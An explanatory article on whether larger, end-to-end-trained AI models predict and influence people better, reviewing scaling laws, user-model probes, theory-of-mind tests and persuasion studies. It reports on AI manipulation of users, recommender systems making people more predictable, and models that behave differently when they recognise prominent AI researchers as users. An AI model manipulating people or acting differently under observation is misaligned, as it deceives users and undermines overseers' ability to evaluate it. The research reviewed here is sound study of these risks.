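# How model size and end-to-end training affect an AI system's ability to predict and influence people

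## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. It passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic to improve the outputs. Neural networks run chatbots such as ChatGPT and help choose the posts and advertisements that people see online. Much of their training material records human behaviour, including what people have written, clicked on, bought or rated highly.

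A common worry is that larger AI systems would be better at manipulating people, even if nobody designed them to do it. This would follow if networks learn more about how people behave as they grow and as developers train more of each system in one piece, and if anyone who can predict what people will do can also steer them.

No single author seems to have argued for the whole claim. The closest is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. According to the essay, small networks rely on shortcuts, while larger ones with enough data get past them. A network that predicted text as well as a person does would need to understand, among much else, what the characters in a scene want and believe. This addresses the part of the claim about predicting people. Whether prediction leads to influence is a separate question, and there is also a difficulty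 with the word "larger".

### Parameters, data and compute

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a network's size. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss at a given point is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gave one in ten.

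Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it with a formula that the field still uses:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token during training. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4.

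Tokens count as much as parameters in the formula, so a larger model may have used less training compute than a smaller one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists both quantities for the models tested. Meta's Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion. Llama3-8B therefore used more than twice as much training compute.

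| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion | 4 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used roughly the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the text. The smaller model, Chinchilla, did better on a wide range of tests, so ranking the two by parameter count would have given the wrong order. Developers have since gone further in the same direction for a commercial reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the cost of running a model depends on its size and not on how long it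 trained, so a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to offer to the public.

"Scale" covers parameters, data and compute together, and a scaling law is a fitted curve that relates scale to loss or to some other measure of performance. The curves are smooth but shallow. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, provided that data is plentiful, and ten times the compute, well spent, still leaves about 89 per cent of it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a fuller version:

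L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from over 400 training runs. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. E stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of scale removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, warns that the slope of such curves can change from one range of scale to another, so each law is a local fit and not a theorem.

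### What developers do after the first training

Training a model only to predict text produces a base model, which few people ever talk to. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the main kinds. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a narrower set of data, such as example dialogues. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, often based on people's preferences. Developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people will rate or react to an output, and use its predictions to choose between outputs or to train the original model.

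Post-training makes the effect of model size hard to isolate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares base models with post-trained ones and finds that the gap between them depends on the task. Commercial chatbots of different sizes have usually had different post-training too, often secret, so a difference in their behaviour could come from either. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of openly available base models the same post-training, on 100,000 example dialogues, so that the models differed mainly in scale. The compute formula covers only pretraining, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has to count the compute for reinforcement learning separately, alongside parameters and tokens.

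### Parts or a whole

Training a system end to end means adjusting all of it, from raw input to final output, for one objective. The alternative is to design the parts separately and join them. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research group that built AI tools for reasoning, uses a search engine as one of its examples.

Designers can build a search engine from parts by splitting the question "is this a good result?" into smaller ones, such as whether the page is trustworthy and whether its author is an expert in the field. They train a small network to answer each question and decide how to combine the answers. They can instead train the engine as a whole, with no separate part for judging expertise. In that case, they turn every page and query into a list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers and the network that matches them until users rate the results highly.

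Suppose users tend to give high ratings to pages that confirm what they already believe. For the engine made of parts to favor those pages, someone would have to decide to reward them, and a colleague could find where that was done. The engine trained as a whole will learn to favor them without anyone deciding that it should, because doing so raises the ratings, and people may never notice.

Ought expects strong pressure towards training systems end to end, because adjusting every part against one overall measure will almost always improve that measure. The parts then lose their separate meaning. The essay's example is MuZero, which plays Go and chess at expert level. Training tuned its three networks together to earn rewards and be consistent with one another, so the network that looks like a model of the game's world need not describe the game in a form a person could read. Many real systems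 are only partly trained end to end, with hand-designed stages and a few components tuned on final results.

The training objective matters at least as much as whether training is end to end. A base model is already trained end to end, but its loss depends only on how well it predicts text, not on how the text affects a reader. If developers train the same network on ratings, or on the time people spend with it, then changing people becomes one way to score well. People usually state the worry without distinguishing these two situations.

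### Predicting, influencing, manipulating

A system predicts behaviour if it puts high probability on what people go on to do, and it influences behaviour if it changes what they do or believe. Either can happen without the other. A pollster can forecast an election to within a point without changing any votes, and a fire alarm can get people to leave a building without having a model of them.

Persuasion is influence through messages or conversation, and researchers measure it against a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues asked adults in the UK how far they agreed with political statements, and had some of them talk to a model instructed to argue for a given position. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between that group and people who had no such conversation.

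Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat it as one of two main forms of persuasion. It exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, while the other form, rational persuasion, offers relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, so a chatbot that changed someone's opinion by lying would not have persuaded them. The broader usage fits the experiments better, because a ten-point shift on an opinion scale looks the same whatever caused it.

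In practice the border between manipulation and honest argument is blurred. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Testing whether influence bypasses a person's judgement can be both too narrow and too broad. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason, and that people often believe what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) discusses another borderline case, graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. Its definition of manipulation does not require intent, so it can be applied to neural networks without settling whether they have intentions.

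A model can also try to manipulate people and fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. The researchers counted how often a model used manipulative tactics and separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or actions. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict these changes. Counting manipulative sentences in a transcript is therefore a poor way to measure influence, and a change of opinion doesn't prove that the model used manipulation.

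### Four steps

The worry holds only if four things are true:

1. Larger networks predict people better.
2. End-to-end training captures regularities in behaviour that no designer specified.
3. Better prediction gives more power to influence.
4. That power has effects outside the laboratory.

If each of these four is 80 per cent likely to be true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

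A falling loss is weak evidence that larger networks predict *people* better, because the loss averages over every kind of text. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares a model that always gets the pronoun right for a character called Janelle with one that guesses between "he" and "she". Any reader would notice the difference, yet it comes to less than 0.02 bits per character of text. So a model's understanding of people could improve enormously while the average loss barely changed. The average could also improve because the model had memorised more football scores. Better evidence would come from a family of models that differ in scale but share their post-training, tested on real people's choices that never appeared in the training data. If the errors fell steadily as the models grew, that would support the claim. If they stayed flat, that would count against it, and so would a simple rule,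 such as "people do what they did last time", that predicted the choices as well as the largest model.

The natural test of end-to-end training is to build two systems on the same data, one from separately designed parts and one trained as a whole, and see which predicts behaviour better. If the end-to-end system does, researchers would also have to identify a pattern in human behaviour that it uses and that no designer put there. Better predictions alone wouldn't show this, because a system can perform superbly with internal parts that correspond to nothing recognisable, as MuZero does. If a hand-built model with a few psychological variables predicted just as well, there would be little reason to credit end-to-end training.

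The link from prediction to influence is easy to assume and hard to establish. To predict, a system needs the probability that a person will act in a certain way. To influence, it needs to know how that probability changes when it sends one message and not another:

P(action | person, message A) − P(action | person, message B)

A network could predict a person's behavior almost perfectly even if every message it could send would have little effect on that behavior. For example, a lifelong party loyalist's vote is easy to predict because nothing anyone says is likely to change it.

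An experiment by Dezfouli and co-workers (2020) directly connects a model of people to influence over them. As proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021) describes it, the researchers trained one network to imitate human players of three simple games, trained a second to steer the imitation, and then tested the second on real people. In one game, the second network secretly chose where to place rewards to make players pick a particular square as often as possible in 100 turns. A full test of whether better prediction brings more influence would also vary the accuracy of the imitation and check whether influence rose with it. The strongest evidence against that link would be a system that became better at predicting people but influenced them no more than before.

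Two things complicate any such test. First, influence can improve prediction, whereas the worry is that prediction improves influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that a recommender system may gain by making its users more predictable. Second, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models persuade better, but the reason might be something other than a better model of people, such as a larger stock of facts. The case for keeping AI systems ignorant of people also depends heavily on the assumption that better prediction leads to greater influence.

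Effects found in the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary life. Participants in experiments are paid to read and reply, but Simon argues that getting someone's attention in the first place is the hard part. Bengio and colleagues add that people in ordinary life face greater consequences for being wrong and hear rival views. Convincing evidence would come from trials that randomly assign people to encounter a system in their normal lives, then record their purchases, donations or votes weeks later. If the effects vanished once people could leave the conversation, that would count against extending the laboratory results to ordinary life. Such trials are scarce partly because researchers cannot ethically expose an unsuspecting public to a harmful manipulator. Akbulut and colleagues kept to low-stakes harms for that reason. The shortage of field evidence is therefore less reassuring than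 it would be if researchers could run these trials freely.

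## Why would a network trained only to predict text come to hold a model of people?

A language model is trained to predict the next token, billions or trillions of times. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns those scores into probabilities. The loss, called cross-entropy loss, depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This task does not involve people explicitly, but they matter because they wrote the text, and what someone writes next depends on who they are, what they know and what they want.

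The sums are easier in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, so that a probability of one half costs exactly 1 bit. Suppose that two equally common kinds of author answer yes-or-no questions. One kind writes "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Half of all the answers are "yes", so a model that cannot tell the authors apart can do no better than to give each answer a probability of 0.5, and it loses 1 bit per answer. A model that can tell them apart gives 0.9 to the likelier answer. Nine times in ten that answer comes and costs 0.15 bits, and one time in ten the other comes and costs 3.32 bits:

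0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

Knowing the kind of author is therefore worth about 0.53 bits per answer.

Text is seldom labeled with the kind of author who wrote it, but the author's earlier words are evidence. After one "yes", Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives a probability of 0.9 that the author is the kind who mostly writes "yes". The chance of another "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The average loss falls to 0.68 bits on the second answer and 0.59 bits on the third.

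A low loss does not show that the network has anything like a model of the author, though. A network that assigned a probability of 0.82 to whatever the author answered last time would do exactly as well on the second answer. The reason to expect something closer to a model is that it would need far fewer links. An author's age shows in spelling, slang, references and choice of subject, and any of these can help to predict the others. Connecting each of a hundred clues directly to each of a hundred predictions would take ten thousand links. If every clue fed into one estimate of the author's age, and every prediction used that estimate, two hundred would be enough.

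### Common patterns come first

How much a fact about the writer lowers the loss depends on how much it changes the predictions and how often it comes up. If the two kinds of author had written "yes" with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, telling them apart would have saved only 0.007 bits. Learning a punctuation habit that saves 0.01 bits on every token lowers the average loss 200 times as much as learning something about jealousy that saves half a bit on one token in ten thousand. A small network therefore lowers its loss most by using its few parameters on punctuation.

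*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the order in which a network would learn. Guessing at random gives a prediction error of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to mean something. Later gains are tiny. For example, fixing mistakes in which someone is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later reduces the error by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, is among the last things the network would learn. The essay's example is a scene in which a dozen dinner guests scheme against one another for power.

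A network can also memorise examples instead of learning the rule behind them. According to the essay, a network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, so it memorises until the data contains more additions than it can hold. By the same reasoning, a network could rely on stock characters until its training text contained too many people who did not fit them. Until GPT-3 changed the author's mind, the essay's author had long found the case for learning everything from prediction "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". The author's doubts were that the faint signals might need more text than exists, or that a network might go on absorbing literal facts and never get further.

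The essay's comparison with people is less convincing. It estimates human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, better than the models of the time, and attributes the gap to understanding. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence compared people with models directly and found the models ahead. Sixty players saw the openings of random web documents and made 18,530 guesses at the next token. They were right 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 49 per cent of the time on the same data. A network with only 125 million parameters beat every player but one, who had made just 70 guesses. The seven players who guessed more than 500 times scored about the same as everyone else, so practice didn't help much. People also did worse than the models in a second experiment, which asked them for probabilities, though the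 researchers trust its exact figures less because people are bad at stating probabilities. The results conflict with Claude Shannon's classic estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for people, but Shannon's two subjects may have been better at the game or more practised, and they worked on a different kind of text.

So a network can surpass people at predicting text long before it learns to follow the intrigue at the dinner table, because much of the score comes from guessing sentence structure and word choice, which readers hardly notice. Predicting text is also a different task from writing it well. People write more coherently than GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, but predict worse, because a writer needs only one good continuation while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones. The essay's argument requires a network that matches people on every text, including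 the rare ones where motives determine what comes next, and an average score can't show that a network does this.

### Features that nobody chose

A designer who wanted to predict what people write could choose features by hand, such as the writer's age or the number of swear words, but the system could then use only those features. End-to-end training lets the network learn its own. The gradient gives the change in the loss for a slight change in each parameter, including those in the early layers, where features form. Training uses the gradient to adjust all these parameters, so it tends to strengthen any combination of clues that lowers the loss, even one that nobody has named.

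The results can be odd. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two networks. One turns the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads, into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's first language as something other than English. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. It still did so after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

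Descriptions of this kind often get details wrong, so the team checked the training data. It contained examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. To predict the language of those responses, a network had to guess the user's original language, so training strengthened whatever helped it guess. The examples came from fine-tuning on example responses, which, like the initial training, rewards the network for raising the probability of the text that follows. The resulting detector of native languages was unintended and relied on spurious cues.

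### Finding a model of the user, and changing it

The usual tool for finding such things is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read one fact off a network's activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, which has 5,120 activations for each token at each layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

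p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights, which the probe learns from examples. To create the examples, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added a line such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and took the activations at the last token. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on conversations held out of training.

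The probes' task was easy, however. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier that only counts short sequences in the text of the conversation, without looking inside any network, and it was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues had asked for conversations that reflected the user's attributes, so the text itself revealed those attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out a model of the user. More generally, the network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about the user than the text does. At best, a probe can show that the network has put that information into a convenient form.

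A probe may also read information that the network doesn't use. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes, shifted the activations along the directions these had found, and asked the model 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the pairs of answers to the two kinds of user for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its activations towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. Garg's objection doesn't apply to this result, because counting words cannot explain why the same question got a different answer.

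Real people reveal less about themselves than imaginary ones, but models can still infer something from their writing. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 accurately inferred demographic facts about people from essays they had written. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used real conversations between people and chatbots. They first found out which gender Llama-3.1-8B assumed the user to be by asking it to write things like the user's obituary. Then they trained another language model, the decoder, to read such assumptions from Llama's activations. The decoder's answers matched the user's real gender 61 per cent of the time and the gender Llama assumed 73 per cent of the time. The higher second figure suggests that the decoder was reading Llama's assumptions, since a decoder that only picked up clues in the text would have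 no obvious reason to share Llama's mistakes.

In the same study, being able to read information from Llama's activations did not always let researchers use it to control the model. They compared a decoder that read a single middle layer with one that read all the layers, and the two were about equally good at reading the information. Altering the activations until the single-layer decoder gave a different answer hardly changed Llama's behaviour, but doing the same with the all-layer decoder did change it.

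In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the information about a user that a model can use. They showed a conversation to one copy of a model and compressed its activations into 128 numbers. They then inserted these numbers into a second copy that had not seen the conversation, and trained the compression until the second copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user as the first would. Shifting the 128 numbers towards a different kind of user flipped 78 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the attribute being changed, compared with 21 per cent for a shift of the same size based on the uncompressed activations and 13 per cent for a random shift. The method was imprecise, as it also flipped 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes, and its advantage was smaller in the other two models. Most of the tests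 asked the model about the user outright, which rarely happens in ordinary use, although in some examples the shift changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation.

Holmov and colleagues also tested older-style probes, which are trained on conversations where users state their attributes or drop obvious hints. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on other conversations of that kind but about 0.4 on natural ones, evidently because they had learned to detect those cues.

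Information about the user can change a model's behaviour without anyone editing its activations. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the name and e-mail address of one of 280 users, who ranged from ordinary Americans to prominent AI researchers. When the user was a prominent researcher, Claude said it was less confident that it would really act as it had just chosen to, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 5 points for the researcher who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude mentioned recognising the user in its written reasoning in fewer than 1 per cent of trials.

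It is still unclear whether such models of the user improve with size. Holmov and colleagues tested only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Choi and colleagues could generally read more from a 70-billion-parameter model than from the 8-billion one, but they selected conversations separately for each model. Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models and found that newer versions did not react consistently more strongly than older ones. All of these models have also had post-training, often on people's ratings. Choi and colleagues expect training on ratings to encourage models of the user by itself, because answers tailored to the reader earn better ratings.

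### Characters who are wrong

Theory-of-mind tests give cleaner evidence about the effects of prediction alone, because researchers have run them on base models, which are trained only to predict text. In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for the marble. Answering "the basket" requires separating where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

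Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages of this kind to 41 openly available models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations. In half of the passages the character saw the object move, so always naming the first location would have scored 50 per cent. The average model scored 56.4 per cent, the best 74.5 per cent and people 82.7 per cent. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to what the character had seen. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points in accuracy, while the amount of training text and further training on instructions made no significant difference. One of the best performers was a base model with 13 billion parameters, so predicting text can produce at least some of this ability without training on ratings. That model was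 less than half the size of the largest ones in the study, so size explained only part of the differences in accuracy.

The models that Trott and colleagues tested are small by current standards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests. It also reports that probes can recover, from inside smaller models, both what a character believes and what is true in the story. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), the probes generally recovered the truth more accurately than the character's belief. The survey adds that representations of belief become more reliable as models grow, but that irrelevant changes of wording still disrupt representations of other people's beliefs.

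The models' answers are similarly fragile. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that when researchers searched for stories the models would get wrong, accuracy fell to 9 per cent for GPT-4o and to zero for Llama-3.1-70B. The paper notes that adults sometimes fail altered versions too, so it is unclear how far models differ from people in this respect. Still, a network that had fully learned the difference between belief and fact should not need the story told in a familiar way. The survey also mentions that a model may correctly describe what someone else thinks and then fail to act on it.

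Sahin and colleagues went on to study how one model, Qwen2.5-14B, gets the answer right. They looked mainly at its attention heads, the components that move information from one place in the text to another. One group of heads detects that Sally's belief no longer fits the facts, and a later group retrieves the matching location. The researchers then replaced Sally with a photograph taken before the marble moved, and with a line of Python code that copies a list before the original changes. The model used mostly the same heads in all three cases. The signal from one case could also replace the signal from another. When added to stories about beliefs, the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers slightly more than the signal from the belief stories did, and the signal from the code had about three quarters of that effect. The belief signal had a weaker effect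 on the other two cases, producing 68 per cent of the normal effect on photographs and 36 per cent on code.

The network therefore handles a person's mistaken belief at least partly the way it handles an out-of-date record. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has machinery that deals only with beliefs. If its predictions about people depend mostly on the shared machinery, training on more computer code might improve them, and a probe that looked only for machinery specific to people could miss much of what those predictions depend on.

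## Do larger models predict what people do more accurately?

Sally is an invented character, and the question of where she will look has one right answer. Real people disagree with one another, choose inconsistently and change over the years, so a model that predicts them has to assign sensible probabilities to several answers.

In 2026 a team of researchers came close to running the ideal test of whether scale helps models predict what people do. They trained 85 language models with the same design on the same collection of web text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations for each. None of the models had any post-training, so little differed between them except scale. But they were all small. With 10²⁰ operations, a developer can train a billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens, and training Chinchilla took roughly 6,000 times as many operations. The team therefore also tested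 35 openly available base models with up to 70 billion parameters, though these came from many developers and differed in many ways besides scale.

The tests drew on existing records of what people had said and done. One was the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about family, religion, politics and other topics. A model was given a respondent's region, sex, generation, education, social class and answers to a few questions. It then assigned a probability to each possible answer to a new question, such as how important family is in that person's life. The team compared these probabilities with the answers people in the region had given.

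Psych-101 is a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. In one experiment, a person repeatedly chooses one of four keys to press, and each press earns points. A model reads the presses and points so far and predicts the next key.

The Americans' Changing Lives survey has interviewed the same US adults at intervals since 1986. The model reads a person's earlier answers and predicts a later one. For example, one person reported talking on the phone with friends or relatives two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, and once a day in 2001 and 2011, and the model has to predict their answer for 2019.

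### A straight line, and how far to trust it

The error fell as compute rose in all three collections, and a simple law described the fall:

error = a − b × log₁₀(compute)

Every tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by the same amount, b. The line accounted for 85 per cent of the variation on the values survey (an r² of 0.85), 88 per cent on the life histories and 97 per cent on the psychology experiment that it fitted best. Since the people were real and almost nothing but scale varied, this is strong evidence that larger models predict people better, at least when people choose from a short list of answers.

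The team also extrapolated from these lines, but those results are less reliable. For survey answers from Myanmar, the best of the 35 open models had an error of 0.48, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual answers match exactly. A model that predicted a 90–10 split when people divided evenly would have an error of about 0.5. Among the 85 small models, the error for Myanmar fell by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute. The team divided 0.48 by 0.25 to get 1.92, and concluded that 10^1.92, or about 83, times the compute would bring the error to roughly zero.

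That is correct if each tenfold increase in compute *subtracts* 0.25 from the error. Scaling laws for language models more often take the form of a power law, in which each tenfold increase *multiplies* the error by a constant. A slope of −0.25 would then mean multiplying by 0.56 each time, and 83 times the compute would leave quite a lot of error:

0.48 × 83^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16

This is about what a model would score if it predicted a 76–24 split and people divided evenly. The team describes its fits as log-linear, and its arithmetic subtracts a fixed amount of error each time compute grows by a given factor. Over a hundredfold range of compute, that straight line is hard to distinguish from a power law. If the error fell from 1.0 to 0.5 over that range, it would be 0.75 after the first tenfold increase on a straight line and 0.71 on a power law. After another hundredfold increase, the straight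 line would reach zero and the power law 0.25.

The linear trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a KL divergence cannot be negative and another tenfold increase would take this one to −0.25. The calculation also takes its slope from the small models and its starting point from a much larger one. The team advises treating such figures as rough magnitudes, which seems right.

The team did a similar calculation for an experiment in which people chose between trying new options and sticking with familiar ones. The best open model predicted 72 per cent of the choices, and the team estimated that about 40 times more compute would raise this to 90 per cent. But people choose partly at random when they explore, and more compute can't make random choices predictable. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for text includes a term, E, for what can't be predicted. The straight line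 has no such term, so it may overestimate how accurate the predictions can become.

### Where more compute helps less

On at least a third of the Psych-101 experiments, the team does not expect scale alone to improve predictions much. In one, the error showed no trend with compute. In seven others, lowering the loss barely increased the number of correct predictions.

The models improved most on games where each option pays out independently and at a steady rate. They did not improve on a similar game in which the payouts are related, so that a player who has tried one option can guess what another will pay. The team suggests that people and models make such guesses in different ways. Results were also weak where payouts drifted over time, where people's attitudes to risk mattered, and where the players included patients with amnesia or schizophrenia. Even larger models that the team had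 fine-tuned on such transcripts mostly did no better on the experiments that had improved least. Someone who wanted to manipulate a person by exploiting their attitude to risk, or a peculiarity that few others share, would therefore be relying on the predictions that improved least with scale.

Scale also improved predictions more for some populations than for others. The team combined the open models' results on standard benchmarks into one measure of general ability. This measure accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how well the models predicted Canadians, but only 8 per cent for people in Myanmar and 6 per cent for people in Pakistan. In a sample of a billion tokens of web text, the names of large Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times and those of cities in Myanmar 761 times. Across eight regions, general ability was more closely related to accuracy where the region's cities appeared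 more often (a rank correlation of 0.8).

The pattern comes from only eight regions and has more than one possible explanation. A model trained on a lot of text by and about Canadians may have learned how they think, or its training text may have included the results of Canadian surveys. Among the 85 models trained on the same text, error for Myanmar fell steadily as compute increased (r² of 0.9). But across models trained on different text, general ability was only weakly related to accuracy there.

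Models' accuracy at predicting Canadians correlated most strongly with their scores on tests of common sense about everyday situations (0.73 and 0.78) and least with their programming scores (0.38). This is weak evidence against the idea that training on code makes a model better at predicting people, although a model's programming skill is only a rough guide to how much code it has read.

Predictions from life histories were the hardest to improve. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65 per cent of the answers correctly. Five more percentage points would require the loss to fall from 0.9 to 0.54, which the team estimates would take more than 1,000 times the compute. Yi has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations, so the improvement would take more than 7 × 10²⁶. The trend levels off at 77 per cent. People often give the same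 answer as last time, so it is also hard to tell how much insight the 65 per cent reflects. A fair comparison would be with a rule that repeats each person's previous answer.

### How well do models predict groups?

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built a broader test with finished models, including commercial ones. They combined 20 datasets of moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires, opinion surveys and even ratings of jokes, from people in more than 130 countries. A model reads a question and a description of the group that answered it, such as US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and predicts what share of them chose each answer. The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that gives every answer the same share:

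score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of equal shares)

The error is the share of people who would have to switch answers for the prediction to come true. Suppose that 80 per cent of people would divert a runaway train to save lives and a model predicts 60 per cent. The model's error is 0.2 and the error of a 50–50 guess is 0.3, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.2/0.3), or about 33. This formula would divide by zero when people split evenly, so in practice the researchers divide by the average error of equal shares across the dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a score below zero means the prediction was worse than guessing equal shares.

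Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Ten models scored below zero. Within a model family, each doubling of the number of parameters generally raised the score by a similar amount.

The individual scores are a little less orderly than that. The chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored −12 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. If the score had kept rising at the same rate per doubling of parameters, the largest model would have reached about 36. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model scored 15.9, higher than the 13.3 of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Size clearly helps, but a model family's training data or design can matter as much as doubling its parameters.

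Extra reasoning before answering lowered both models' scores. Claude's fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when it was asked to think step by step. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb. Among eight models, scores correlated strongly with performance on a hard test of broad knowledge and reasoning (0.94) and much less with performance in advanced mathematics (0.48).

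The models did best on surveys of stated opinions. They did worse on gambles and moral dilemmas, where people had to choose what to do. On questionnaires about Machiavellian attitudes or conspiracy theories, even the leading models were often less accurate than simply predicting that equal shares of people would choose each answer. Advertisers and political campaigns care mostly about what people do, so the survey results probably overstate how useful the models would be to them.

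### Post-training removes some of the variety

On the same benchmark, the researchers compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (the answers are spread evenly). When people nearly all agreed, instruction training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94) and disappeared at around 0.8, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions.

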